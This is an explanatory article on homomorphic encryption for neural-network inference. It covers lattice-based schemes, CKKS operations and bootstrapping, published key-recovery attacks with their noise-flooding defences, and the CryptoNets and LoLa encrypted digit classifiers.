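# Homomorphic encryption for neural networks: encrypted inference, client-server training and the cost of both

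## What homomorphic encryption does, and what a neural network needs from it

Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a computer calculate with numbers it cannot read. The computer adds or multiplies encrypted values to get an encrypted result, which the holder of the secret key can decrypt to get the sum or product of the original numbers. Most of the computation in a neural network is addition and multiplication, so a server could run one on a patient's encrypted scan without being able to read the scan. Cryptographers posed the general problem of computing on encrypted data in 1978, but nobody knew whether it could be solved until Craig Gentry published a construction in 2009. Since then, the obstacle has been the amount of computation it requires.

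Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, such as files on a cloud service's disks or a prompt sent from a browser, but the service has to decrypt the prompt to answer it. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation…*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that the provider of a hosted language model has direct access to whatever its users type, including medical and commercial secrets.

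HE is one of several ways to close the gap. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, describe a clinician who wants a language model to summarise a patient's history. The clinic could run the model on its own machines, if it can get the weights and has the hardware. It could use a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor. Several companies already sell this, but the clinic would have to trust the chip's maker. Multi-party computation splits the work between parties so that none of them sees the whole input, but they must exchange a lot of data. HE requires no trust in the server's hardware and no communication while the server works, but it needs more computation. In January 2026, Pindado, Spendlhofer and colleagues (2026), in *SoK of Private Deep Neural Network Inference with Approximate Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, judged that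 running time and memory limited encrypted inference (running a trained network on encrypted input) to severely reduced models. The same year, however, Fan and colleagues ran all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, or pieces of text.

### Who holds the key

Any such system has a data owner, who has the prompt or image; a model owner, who has the trained weights; and a server, meaning the machine and whoever operates it. With a commercial chatbot, the same company owns the model and operates the server. When a hospital runs a licensed model on rented cloud machines, the hospital, the model's licensor and the cloud provider are three separate parties.

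Usually, only the data owner holds the secret key. In the system of Fan and colleagues, the client splits the prompt into tokens, looks up the list of numbers that represents each token, and encrypts those numbers. It sends the server the encrypted numbers along with evaluation keys, which are large public keys that let the server compute on ciphertexts (encrypted values) but not decrypt them. The server holds the weights unencrypted, runs the network on the ciphertexts and returns an encrypted result. Everything that depends on the prompt stays encrypted throughout, including the activations, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next.

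The security claim assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol while its operator tries to learn what it can from everything the machine receives. That assumption is reasonable for a company that wants to keep its customers and might also like to mine their data, but not for an intruder. The guarantee does not cover a server that secretly runs a cheaper model or tampers with the encrypted answer. Tampering is easy, because a scheme that lets outsiders compute on ciphertexts also lets them change ciphertexts. Fan and colleagues exclude such a malicious server, along with side-channel attacks (inferring secrets from things like power use or timing), denial of service and leaks through the pattern of memory access. They treat the length of the prompt and the running time as public. The weights are public too, so their design protects the user from the provider but does not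 keep the provider's model secret. Other systems differ in whom they protect and from whom.

### What a server can compute without reading

The homomorphic property is an equation. Write Enc for encryption and Dec for decryption. A scheme is homomorphic for addition if there is an operation ⊞ on ciphertexts, which anyone can carry out without the secret key, such that

Dec(Enc(x) ⊞ Enc(y)) = x + y.

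Textbook RSA has the corresponding property for multiplication. It encrypts a number m as mᵉ mod n, where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Take n = 33 and e = 3. Then 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 64 mod 33 = 31. Multiplying the two ciphertexts gives 8 × 31 = 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. The encryption of 8, the product of 2 and 4, is 8³ mod 33 = 512 mod 33, and that is also 17. (Nobody should use RSA in this bare form, since the same message always gives the same ciphertext.)

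RSA as used here is partially homomorphic, meaning it supports one kind of operation, any number of times. Paillier's scheme of 1999 is partially homomorphic for addition, which is enough to total numbers from many contributors. A levelled scheme supports both addition and multiplication up to a depth fixed in advance, where depth is the number of multiplications that must be done in sequence. Computing x⁸ by squaring three times has depth three, while eight independent products have depth one. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) supports both operations with no limit on depth. Since additions and multiplications of bits are enough to build any logic circuit, a fully homomorphic scheme can in principle compute anything. In practice, many systems use a scheme capable of full homomorphism only up to a fixed depth, because the step that removes the limit takes a lot of computation.

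Each layer of a neural network begins with a linear step, which multiplies the incoming numbers by weights and adds up the results. This is written y = Wx + b, where x is the input, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. The convolutions in image classifiers are also linear. A nonlinear step follows, because without one any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. Image networks often use ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Transformers, the networks behind language models, use softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions by computing e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. They also normalise values by dividing them by a measure of their spread.

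The linear part suits HE well. When the server knows the weights, nearly all the multiplications are between an encrypted number and an unencrypted one, which takes less computation than multiplying two encrypted numbers. Attention, the part of a transformer that weighs each token against the others, is an exception. It multiplies queries by keys, and the resulting proportions by values. All of these derive from the prompt, so both factors are encrypted.

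The nonlinear steps do not fit at all. Whatever one builds out of additions and multiplications is a polynomial, and ReLU, the exponential and division are not polynomials. An ordinary processor computes ReLU by checking the sign of x. A server that cannot see the sign cannot branch on it. So the designer has to put a polynomial in place of the function, and a polynomial is a good stand-in only over a limited range. Among quadratics the best fit to ReLU between −1 and 1 is

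x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16,

which is never off by more than 1/16 in that interval. At x = 4, where ReLU gives 4, this polynomial gives just over 10.

A wider range or a smaller error requires a polynomial of higher degree. Fan and colleagues use a standard bound from approximation theory, which shows that a degree of h(C/τ)^(1/s) is sufficient, where h is half the length of the interval, τ is the tolerated error, s measures the function's smoothness and C is a constant that depends on the function. For ReLU, whose kink at zero makes s equal to 1, doubling the interval or halving the tolerated error doubles that degree. Smooth functions need a lower degree, but it still grows with the interval. A higher degree requires more multiplications in sequence, and therefore more depth. Every value in a ciphertext goes through the same polynomial, so the largest value sets the degree for all of them. People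 who build encrypted networks therefore worry about a few unusually large activations that would go unnoticed in the same network without encryption.

Softmax, for example, can be approximated using only additions and multiplications. Lim and colleagues describe one common method, which approximates the exponential eˣ as (1 + x/2ᵏ) raised to the power 2ᵏ, with k equal to 7 or 8. With k = 7, the server multiplies x by the constant 1/128, adds 1 and squares the result seven times. For x = 1 this gives 2.708, where the true value is 2.718. Softmax also divides by the encrypted total a, so the server needs 1/a. Newton's method approximates this without division by starting from a rough guess g and repeatedly replacing it with g(2 − ag). If a is 4 and the first guess is 0.2, the next guesses are 0.24, 0.2496 and 0.2499994. Each round takes two multiplications, one after the other. Range is a problem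 here too, because the exponential makes large scores very large and brings very negative ones so close to zero that they are lost in the ciphertext's noise. Systems therefore subtract a constant or an estimate of the largest score beforehand.

Some designers replace softmax or normalisation with functions that take less computation under encryption, then retrain the network, so they can't use an existing model unchanged. Others approximate the original functions closely, which lets them keep the trained weights but requires greater multiplicative depth.

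### A ciphertext in small numbers

The reason depth matters so much lies in how the ciphertexts are made. The fully homomorphic schemes in practical use belong to lattice cryptography, which hides a message partly by adding a small random error to it. A toy version fits on one line:

b = a·s + Δm + e mod q.

Here m is the message and s is the secret key, a list of numbers. The list a is chosen at random for each encryption and sent unencrypted with b. The dot product a·s is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The error e is small, and multiplying m by the scaling factor Δ keeps the error from obscuring the message. With q = 1,024 and Δ = 64, there are sixteen possible messages, 0 to 15, whose scaled values are 64 apart.

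Suppose s = (3, 5) and we encrypt the number 3 with error 2. If the random list a is (410, 87), then a·s is 1,665, which is 641 mod 1,024, and b = 641 + 192 + 2 = 835. If we then encrypt 5 with error −3 and the random list (733, 198), a·s is 117 mod 1,024 and b = 117 + 320 − 3 = 434. Someone who sees (410, 87) and 835 but doesn't know s has no obvious way to tell that the message was 3.

To add the two messages, the server adds the ciphertexts entry by entry, which gives the list (119, 285) and b = 245. The key holder computes a·s = 758 and subtracts it from 245, which leaves 511 mod 1,024. The nearest multiple of 64 is 512, or 8 × 64, so the answer is 8. The errors also add, to 2 − 3 = −1, and rounding removes them.

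Multiplying the first ciphertext by a weight of 4, as a network would, changes the list to (616, 348) and b to 268. Decryption gives 776. The nearest multiple of 64 is 768, or 12 × 64, so the answer is 12, which is correct. But the error has grown from 2 to 8, because the weight multiplies the error along with the message.

Rounding works only while the error stays below Δ/2, here 32. If the number 1 is encrypted with error 3 and multiplied by 11, the error grows to 33. The key holder then gets 11 × 64 + 33 = 737, which rounds to 12 × 64, and has no sign that the answer should be 11 instead of 12. Cryptographers call the error in a ciphertext its noise, and much of the engineering in this field goes into keeping it low. Multiplying two ciphertexts together adds more noise than multiplying one by a weight, because each message then multiplies the other's noise.

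The security depends on the noise. Without these errors, an attacker could take two ciphertexts of known messages and easily solve two linear equations for the two unknown entries of s. With errors, finding s from many pairs of a and a·s + e mod q is the learning with errors (LWE) problem, which *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025) sets out in this form. A two-number key gives no protection because anyone could try all the possibilities, but real keys are long enough that the best known attacks on ordinary computers are infeasible.

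Practical schemes use a variant called Ring-LWE, which replaces the lists with polynomials. The extra algebraic structure makes computation faster and keys smaller, and it lets one ciphertext hold thousands of numbers, but it may also make the encryption easier to attack. In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm, discovered by an AI model, that solves some versions of Ring-LWE in on the order of n^(log n) steps for a ring of degree n, far fewer than cryptographers had believed necessary. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that Ring-LWE no longer counts as hard for quantum computers. He adds that the attack needs a machine nobody has, and that its constants apparently make it impractical even on such a machine. CIRG, a group of cryptographers, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that attacking the smallest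 versions of the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, though CIRG mentions separate work that gives slightly faster classical attacks on structured lattices.

It is less clear how far this reassurance applies to homomorphic encryption. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, points out that the standards use rings of degree 256 to 1,024, much smaller than the attack requires. Encrypted neural networks commonly use degrees of 32,768 or 65,536, and the attack becomes more effective as the degree grows. Security also depends heavily on the modulus and the size of the errors, and CIRG's estimate does not cover HE parameters. Nobody has shown a practical attack, but a server can store today's ciphertexts indefinitely. Aaronson expects the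 field to retreat to unstructured lattices, which would hurt HE more than key exchange because HE would lose the packing described below.

### The CKKS toolkit and a single neuron

Most encrypted neural networks use CKKS, a scheme named after Jung Hee Cheon, Andrey Kim, Miran Kim and Yongsoo Song, who published it in 2017. It performs approximate arithmetic on real or complex numbers, much as neural networks already do.

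CKKS first encodes a list of numbers as one polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Tang's *CKKS Homomorphic Encryption Part 1* gives an example with a ring of degree 4 and Δ = 64, in which the two complex numbers 3 + 4i and 2 − i become the polynomial 160 + 91X + 160X² + 45X³. Evaluating the polynomial at two fixed points and dividing by 64 gives about 3.008 + 4.003i and 1.992 − 0.997i. The errors come from rounding the coefficients, and a larger Δ reduces them. The positions that hold separate numbers are called slots. A ring of degree N provides N/2 of them, so a ciphertext of degree 65,536 carries 32,768 numbers. Adding or multiplying two encoded polynomials adds or multiplies the numbers slot by slot. An encoded but unencrypted list is called a plaintext, and the server encodes its weights as plaintexts.

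The server has four basic operations on slots:

| Operation | Effect in each slot | Levels used | Evaluation key needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | x + y | none | no |
| Plaintext multiplication | x times a number the server can read | one | no |
| Ciphertext multiplication | x times y, both encrypted | one | yes |
| Rotation by k | every number moves k slots along, in a circle | none | yes, a different one for each k |

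Levels are needed because multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scales. Scaled by 64, the numbers 3 and 5 become 192 and 320. Their product is 61,440, or 15 × 64², which has one factor of 64 too many. The server therefore divides by Δ, here 64, after a multiplication and gets 960, or 15 × 64. This step is called rescaling, and it also reduces the noise. With the errors from the earlier example, the server multiplies 194 by 317 and gets 61,498, an error of 58. After division by 64 and rounding, the error is 1. Tang explains that noise therefore grows in proportion to the depth of the calculation, whereas repeated multiplication without rescaling would make it grow exponentially.

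Rescaling also divides the modulus q by Δ. A fresh ciphertext starts with a modulus of q₀ × Δᴸ, and each multiplication removes one factor of Δ. The number of factors left is the ciphertext's level, which is in effect the number of successive multiplications it can still undergo. More levels require a larger starting modulus, which requires a larger ring to stay secure.

CKKS also differs from the toy scheme in that decryption does not round the noise away. The key holder gets the answer plus a small error, as with floating-point arithmetic, and the designer picks parameters that keep the error below the precision the network needs. The leftover noise is a security risk because it depends on the secret key. In 2020, Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio recovered secret keys from decrypted results in several configurations of four widely used libraries, which have since added countermeasures. A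 client is not exposed to the attack if it keeps the decrypted answers private, but it might be if it passes them back to the server.

Evaluation keys let the server convert the results of multiplication and rotation back into ordinary ciphertexts. A CKKS ciphertext is a pair of polynomials, and the key holder decrypts it by multiplying the second by the secret key s and adding the first. Multiplying two ciphertexts produces three polynomials, the last of which must be multiplied by s² during decryption. The evaluation key contains an encryption of s² (times a large constant) under s, which the server uses to fold the third polynomial into the other two. Rotation needs a similar conversion, known as key switching. Lim and colleagues rank ciphertext multiplications and rotations as the most computationally demanding operations after the refresh step that restores levels.

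That is enough to compute a neuron. Suppose one ciphertext holds the inputs (3, 1, 4, 2) in four slots, and the server has the unencrypted weights (2, −1, 0.5, 1). One plaintext multiplication gives (6, −1, 2, 2). The server now has to sum these four products, but addition works only slot by slot. So it rotates a copy by two places, to (2, 2, 6, −1), and adds it to the original, giving (8, 1, 8, 1). It then rotates a copy of that by one place, to (1, 8, 1, 8), and adds again. Every slot now holds 9, the dot product. The documentation page *ckks operations* describes the same procedure as a rotation tree, in which each round doubles the number of terms in the sum, so 4,096 inputs take twelve rotations. The whole calculation uses one level.

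Computing a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons one neuron at a time would take 49,152 rotations. Packing, the choice of how to lay a matrix out over the slots, can reduce that number. If the server stores the weights by diagonals, it can multiply each diagonal by a copy of the input rotated to match and add up the products, which gives all 4,096 outputs together after 4,095 rotations. The baby-step giant-step method splits each rotation into a small and a large one and shares the small ones between diagonals, which reduces the count to 126. Some systems instead fill the slots with several queries at once. This also saves rotations, but the queries must come from users who share a key, or from one user who has many ready at the same time.

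After the dot product, the server adds the neuron's constant and applies the polynomial that stands in for ReLU. The polynomial uses at least one more level, leaving the rest for the next layer. Once the levels run out, the server can still add, but it cannot multiply again until it restores them with a slow refresh operation called bootstrapping.

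## Gentry's 2009 scheme and its successors

Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos posed the general problem of computing on encrypted data in 1978 but could not find a secure scheme. Over the next three decades, cryptographers found many schemes that could either add or multiply, but their attempts to do both without limit were insecure. Gentry invented bootstrapping in 2009, eight years before CKKS appeared.

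In *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, Gentry requires that the encrypted result of computing a function f be no longer than a fresh ciphertext and no slower to decrypt, however complicated f is. This rules out a trivial solution in which the server returns the ciphertexts with a description of f, and the client decrypts the data and computes f itself. Under any scheme, the server must process every encrypted record, because skipping some would reveal that they were irrelevant. Binary search, which normally checks about 20 of a million sorted entries, therefore loses its advantage. This slows neural networks less than databases, since most networks do the same arithmetic on every input anyway.

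### A scheme for shallow circuits

Gentry's original scheme used lattices, but his paper also explains the idea with a simpler scheme on whole numbers, which he devised with Marten van Dijk, Shai Halevi and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit, the sender picks a small random number, even for 0 and odd for 1, and adds a random multiple of p. To decrypt, the key holder finds the distance from the ciphertext to the nearest multiple of p, called the noise, and checks whether it is odd or even.

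With p = 101, one encryption of 1 is 3 + 57 × 101 = 5,760, and another is 5 + 83 × 101 = 8,388. Their sum is 8 above a multiple of 101. Since 8 is even, it decrypts to 0, which is correct for bits, where 1 + 1 = 0. Their product, 48,314,880, is 15 above a multiple and decrypts to 1. Adding ciphertexts therefore adds their noise, and multiplying them multiplies it. Multiplying the product by 5,760 raises the noise to 45, and doing so again raises it to 135. Because 135 is more than p, the result is only 34 above the nearest multiple. Since 34 is even, the key holder gets 0 instead of 1.

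The lattice version replaces the multiples of p with the points of a regular grid in many dimensions. A ciphertext is a point slightly off the grid, and the offset contains the message. The secret key describes the grid by short, nearly perpendicular vectors, which make it easy to find the nearest grid point, while the public key uses long, skewed vectors that do not help find it. The sum of two grid points is always a grid point, but ordinary lattices have no such rule for products. Gentry used ideal lattices because their points represent polynomials and stay on the grid when multiplied. The product of two ciphertexts is then also close to the grid, and its offset is the product of their offsets. As with whole numbers, the offsets soon grow too large, so the scheme can run only shallow circuits.

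### Decrypting without seeing the result

Decryption removes noise, but only the client can decrypt. Gentry solved this by having the server run decryption under encryption. Decryption is a computation that takes a ciphertext and a secret key as inputs, so a homomorphic scheme might be able to carry it out on an encrypted key.

The server holds a noisy ciphertext c, which encrypts a message m under a first key, and the bits of that secret key encrypted under a second key. It encrypts the bits of c with the second public key, so m is now encrypted twice. It then runs the decryption circuit on the encrypted bits of c and of the first secret key, which removes the inner layer and leaves m encrypted under the second key. Gentry compares this to working in a locked glovebox whose gloves stiffen after a minute. The worker puts the box inside a second glovebox that contains the first box's key,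 and unlocks the first box there.

The decryption circuit rounds away the old noise, just as it would on the client's machine. Running the circuit adds new noise, but the amount depends on the circuit and the noise in the encrypted key bits, not on how close c was to failing. If the scheme can run its own decryption circuit and then one more addition or multiplication, the server can alternate between refreshing and computing indefinitely. Gentry calls such a scheme bootstrappable.

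If each refresh uses a new key, the client must fix the number of refreshes in advance, so the scheme is still only levelled. To remove the limit, the client encrypts the secret key under itself and the server uses that one encryption for every refresh. This is safe only if the scheme is circular-secure, meaning that an encryption of the key under itself reveals nothing. The usual security proofs do not cover that case. Gentry knew of no attack on the scheme but could not prove that none existed. CKKS evaluation keys, which contain an encryption of s² under s, rely on the same kind of assumption.

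The whole-number scheme still could not evaluate its own decryption circuit. To decrypt, the key holder divides c by p and rounds. Multiplying c by 1/p, when both are very long numbers, takes a polynomial whose degree is roughly the number of bits in p, and the scheme can handle only a fraction of that degree. Gentry therefore "squashed" the decryption circuit by moving most of the computation out of it. The public key gains a long list of numbers, a few of which add up to 1/p (give or take an even number), and the secret key now identifies those few. Anyone can multiply c by every number on the list beforehand. The computation under encryption then only has to select a few of the products and add them up, which takes a polynomial of much lower degree.

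But the list is a hint about p, so squashing also requires the assumption that nobody can efficiently find the right few numbers in it. Later schemes based on learning with errors did not need the hint.

### Thirty minutes for one bit

Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren made the first attempt to implement the lattice scheme in 2010. They got the shallow part working but not the bootstrapping. They estimated that the squashed decryption circuit would have a degree of a few hundred, which would require a lattice of about 130 million dimensions, and their method could not generate keys beyond 2,048. In 2011 Gentry and Halevi, in *Implementing Gentry's Fully-Homomorphic Encryption Scheme*, reduced the degree to 15 and found a much faster way to generate keys. That was enough to run the whole scheme on a single processor. Their slides of the year before, *A Working Implementation of Fully Homomorphic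 Encryption*, give the following measurements:

| Lattice dimension | Key generation | Public key | One bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 ("toy") | 2.4 seconds | 17 MB | 6 seconds |
| 2,048 ("small") | 40 seconds | 70 MB | 31 seconds |
| 8,192 ("medium") | 8 minutes | 285 MB | 3 minutes |
| 32,768 ("large") | 2 hours | 2.3 GB | 30 minutes |

Gentry and Halevi thought the two largest settings might be secure in practice, based on what they called a rather crude analysis. Each bootstrapping refreshed a single encrypted bit. In the largest setting, that bit was encrypted as a number about 13 million bits long, or 1.6 megabytes. Even with one refresh per logic gate, a circuit of 1,000 gates would have taken three weeks, and a small neural network has millions of gates.

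### Four successors

*Attacks Against the CPA-D Security of Exact FHE Schemes* (Stehlé, 2024) dates BGV and BFV to 2012, the TFHE family to 2015 and CKKS to 2017. These later schemes gained most of their speed by choosing messages better suited to the task and, in three of the four, by packing thousands of messages into one ciphertext.

| Scheme | Messages | Messages per ciphertext | Effect of bootstrapping |
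|---|---|---|---|
| BGV, BFV | whole numbers modulo t, exact | up to thousands | reduces noise |
| TFHE | bits or numbers of a few bits, exact | usually one | reduces noise and applies a lookup table |
| CKKS | real or complex numbers, approximate | thousands | restores levels but leaves the error |

BGV and BFV differ mainly in where they put the message. BFV multiplies it by a large factor to keep it clear of the noise, like the toy scheme with Δ = 64. BGV leaves the message in the low digits and makes the noise a multiple of t, much like the whole-number scheme with t = 2. From time to time, BGV also shrinks the ciphertext and its modulus together to reduce the noise. CKKS later used the same operation for rescaling. Neural network weights are fractions, so a designer using BGV or BFV has to scale them up to whole numbers. If the inputs and weights are scaled by 64, the results after three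 layers are scaled by 64⁴, or about 17 million. Rounding them back down takes a lot of computation in either scheme, so t has to be large enough to hold them.

TFHE bootstraps quickly because its messages are small, and it can apply any function to the message in the process. In the toy scheme, the key holder computes b − a·s, gets one of 1,024 values and rounds it to one of 16 messages. A TFHE server would prepare a list with 1,024 positions and write in each the desired output for the message to which that position rounds, so that every output appears 64 times in a row. It then has to rotate the list by b − a·s without knowing s. Rotating by b is easy, since b is public. The key in TFHE is a list of bits, which the server holds in encrypted form. For each key bit, the server prepares one copy of the list rotated by the matching entry of a and one left as it was, and uses the encrypted bit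 to select between them. At the end, the first position holds an encryption of the right output, with noise that does not depend on the old noise. (Real tables also have to allow for a change of sign halfway round.)

TFHE can evaluate ReLU with a lookup table as easily as any other function, so it doesn't need to replace ReLU with a polynomial. But the server has to bootstrap every activation separately, and values with more bits need a much longer table. CKKS, by contrast, handles thousands of activations at once. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) describes CKKS as the dominant scheme for approximate arithmetic, available in nearly every major library that offers such arithmetic.

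### How CKKS gets its levels back

The four inventors of CKKS and Kyoohyung Han published a bootstrapping method for CKKS in 2018. A ciphertext on its last level has a small modulus q₀. The server first raises the modulus by treating the same numbers as a ciphertext with a much larger modulus Q. This takes almost no computation, but it changes what the ciphertext decrypts to.

The toy ciphertext with the list (410, 87) and b = 835 shows why. With the key (3, 5), a·s is 1,665, and 835 − 1,665 = −830. Modulo 1,024, this is 194, which is the scaled message, 192, plus its error of 2. With a modulus of a million, the result stays at −830, which is 194 − 1,024. In general, the raised ciphertext decrypts to u + kq₀, where u is the wanted value and k is an unknown whole number. The server has to remove kq₀ without seeing k.

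The function that removes it is reduction modulo q₀, whose graph is a sawtooth. No polynomial follows the jumps of a sawtooth closely, but it does not have to if u is always small compared with q₀. Then u + kq₀ is always near a multiple of q₀, where the sawtooth almost coincides with a sine wave:

u ≈ (q₀/2π) · sin(2π(u + kq₀)/q₀).

With q₀ = 1,024, the value 194 is too large for this, and the formula gives 151. With q₀ = 65,536, it gives 193.99. The server evaluates a polynomial that approximates the sine. Since k can take dozens of values, the polynomial has to match the sine over dozens of periods, which requires a high degree. Designers often choose secret keys with few nonzero entries to keep the range of k small.

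The unwanted multiples of q₀ are in the coefficients of the ciphertext's polynomial, but CKKS multiplies slot by slot. The server therefore moves the coefficients into slots, evaluates the sine, and moves them back. Moving them into slots requires multiplying them by a large matrix, which takes many rotations. Together, the three steps typically use about fifteen of the new levels, so a ciphertext raised to 25 levels has about ten left for the network.

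Gentry's bootstrapping reduces the noise, but the CKKS version does not because it has no rounding step. The error already in the encrypted value remains, and approximating the sine adds a little more. A network that bootstraps dozens of times has to keep the total error small enough for the precision it needs. If an activation exceeds the range the designer assumed, the encrypted value also becomes too large for the sine to give the correct result.

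### Why a decrypted answer can reveal the key

The error that CKKS leaves in its answers is also the basis of the attack in Li and Micciancio (2021), *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*. Suppose that the toy scheme did not round. For the two ciphertexts with b = 835 and b = 434, the key holder would then announce 194 and 317 instead of 3 and 5. Anyone who has the ciphertexts can subtract:

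410s₁ + 87s₂ = 835 − 194 = 641 (mod 1,024)

733s₁ + 198s₂ = 434 − 317 = 117 (mod 1,024)

These two error-free equations in two unknowns give s = (3, 5). In CKKS itself, a single ciphertext is often enough to find s, because multiplying by a polynomial amounts to thousands of such equations.

The attacker only needs to see the ciphertext of a result and its decryption at nearly full precision. Li and Micciancio tested the attack on libraries including HEAAN, SEAL, HElib and PALISADE, with a ring of degree 65,536 and a nominal security level well above 256 bits. They computed variances, logistic functions and exponentials on encrypted data, with 100 runs for each setting. In most settings they recovered the key every time. The exceptions were mostly settings with very large values, where floating-point rounding obscured the noise. Each run took between a few seconds and a minute, most of it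 spent on key generation and the encrypted computation. More accurate libraries were easier to attack, and deeper computations offered no real protection.

The attack did not contradict the security proof for CKKS, because the proof uses the standard definition, IND-CPA, which does not let the attacker see decrypted results. IND-CPA requires that an attacker who chooses two messages and receives an encryption of one be unable to tell which it is. With an exact scheme, an attacker who knows the inputs and the function can compute the result without seeing it decrypted. An approximate result also contains noise, which the attacker could not have computed. Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger definition, IND-CPA-D, in which the attacker also sees decryptions of honestly computed results.

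The danger arises when people share decrypted results. *Making CKKS More Secure*, from the developers of the widely used OpenFHE library, gives the example of several organisations that encrypt their data under one public key and receive a decrypted model trained on all of it. Any of them might be able to recover the secret key from the model and read the others' data.

#### The price of hiding the noise

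The main defence is for the key holder to add random noise to a result before releasing it, enough to mask the noise that depends on the key. In 2022 Li, Micciancio and colleagues proved in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption using Differential Privacy* that this works and calculated how much noise it takes. For 1,024 released results at the usual 128-bit security level, each result loses about 79 bits of precision, and each lost bit doubles the error. If the designer accepts a chance of about 2⁻⁶⁴ that an attacker with unlimited computing power learns something, the loss falls to about 47 bits, which still multiplies the error by more than a hundred trillion. They also proved that the loss cannot be much smaller, since the number of bits lost must be at least about a quarter of the security level.

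The server has to compute at much higher precision from the start to return a useful answer, which uses up modulus that could have supported more levels. If a library supports 64 bits of precision, an application that needs 32 leaves too little room for the noise that security requires. An application that needs only 8 or 16 bits, as many neural networks do, leaves enough. Libraries that support 128-bit precision have enough room even for the 32-bit application.

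The amount of noise added has to match the worst error the computation could produce. Nabokov (2024), in *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, describes attacks that recover the key when the designer uses an average-case estimate instead. The defence can also fail if the designer chooses the parameters for one computation and the server runs another. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) uses OpenFHE in its default mode, which leaves noise flooding off, and claims no IND-CPA-D security. To get that security, a user has to turn on noise flooding, run a separate pass to estimate the noise and generate a new key pair. *HE-OFT* (2026), a system for jointly fine-tuning a model, adds eight times the noise of a fresh ciphertext. Its library uses this value in tests, but the proof requires several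 orders of magnitude more.

#### The exact schemes are affected too

In 2024, Cheon, Choe and colleagues and, separately, Checri, Sirdey and colleagues, in *On the practical CPAD security of "exact" and threshold FHE schemes*, showed that BGV, BFV and TFHE are vulnerable too. Cryptographers had believed these schemes were immune because they round the noise away. But rounding sometimes fails, and a failure reveals information about the noise. Suppose an attacker has a toy encryption of 0 with an error of 3 and can have sums of copies of it decrypted. Ten copies have an error of 30 and correctly decrypt to 0. Eleven have an error of 33, which is over the limit of 32, and decrypt to 1. The error must therefore be 3, the only whole number between 32/11 and 32/10. Subtracting it from b leaves an equation without noise, as in the attack on CKKS.

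An exact scheme can prevent this without losing precision by making wrong decryptions so rare that an attacker will never see one. This requires larger parameters or more frequent bootstrapping, and the parameters must suit the computation the server actually runs. But Zama, which develops TFHE software, reports in *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that one of its methods for TFHE typically squares the failure probability, for example from 2⁻⁶⁴ to 2⁻¹²⁸, with negligible extra computation.

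## CryptoNets and ResNet-20: encrypted image classification

*CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016) was the first practical demonstration of a neural network on encrypted data, seven years after Gentry's construction. It classified encrypted images of handwritten digits with 99% accuracy on a single PC. The images came from MNIST, a standard test collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures. The server holds the weights unencrypted and returns ten encrypted scores per image, one for each digit, and the client picks the highest.

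The network needs only additions and multiplications. It replaces ReLU with squaring, which takes one ciphertext multiplication. Pooling layers shrink the image by summarising small blocks of neighbouring values. Most keep the largest value in each block, but finding it requires comparisons, so CryptoNets uses the average. Averaging is linear, so the server can merge it with the linear layers on either side. The merged network consists of a convolution that produces 845 values, a squaring, a layer of 100 neurons, another squaring and a final layer of ten neurons. It is shallow enough for a levelled scheme, so CryptoNets does no bootstrapping.

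### One slot for each image

CryptoNets can classify about 59,000 images per hour because it packs up to 4,096 images into each batch. The client sends 784 ciphertexts, one for each pixel position. Each ciphertext has 4,096 slots, and each slot holds that pixel from a different image. To compute a neuron, the server multiplies each ciphertext by a weight and adds the results. The numbers it adds are always in the same slot of different ciphertexts, so it never needs a rotation.

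A full batch of 4,096 images took about 250 seconds, or 0.06 seconds per image. A client with only one image waits just as long, because the server does the same multiplications on the same 784 ciphertexts whether the other 4,095 slots hold images or zeros. CryptoNets therefore has high throughput (images per hour) but also high latency (the wait for an answer). It suits a hospital that processes thousands of scans overnight, but not a doctor who needs one patient's result quickly.

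*Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference* (Brutzkus, Elisha and Gilad-Bachrach, 2018) reduced the wait with a system called LoLa. The original CryptoNets software took 205 seconds on an eight-core cloud machine. Rewriting it for a newer encryption library, with better memory management and several threads, cut that to 24.8 seconds. Changing the layout then cut it to 2.2 seconds for the same network, with the same 98.95% accuracy. LoLa also uses BFV instead of the original encryption scheme, in which cryptographers had found weaknesses.

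LoLa spreads one image over the ciphertext slots. The first convolution applies a 5-by-5-pixel window at 169 positions in the image. The client sends 25 ciphertexts, one for each cell of the window, and each holds the pixels that appear in that cell at all 169 positions. The server multiplies each ciphertext by the weight for its cell and adds the results, which gives all 169 outputs of one filter without a rotation. It repeats this for five filters and joins the results into one ciphertext of 845 values with four rotations. It can then square all the values with one multiplication, while CryptoNets needs 845 multiplications. For the 100-neuron layer, the server puts eight copies of the 845 values into one ciphertext and computes eight neurons at a time, so it needs 13 rounds instead of 100.

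LoLa has lower latency than CryptoNets but also lower throughput. At 2.2 seconds per image, it classifies about 1,600 images an hour, less than 3% of the CryptoNets figure, although the two teams used different machines.

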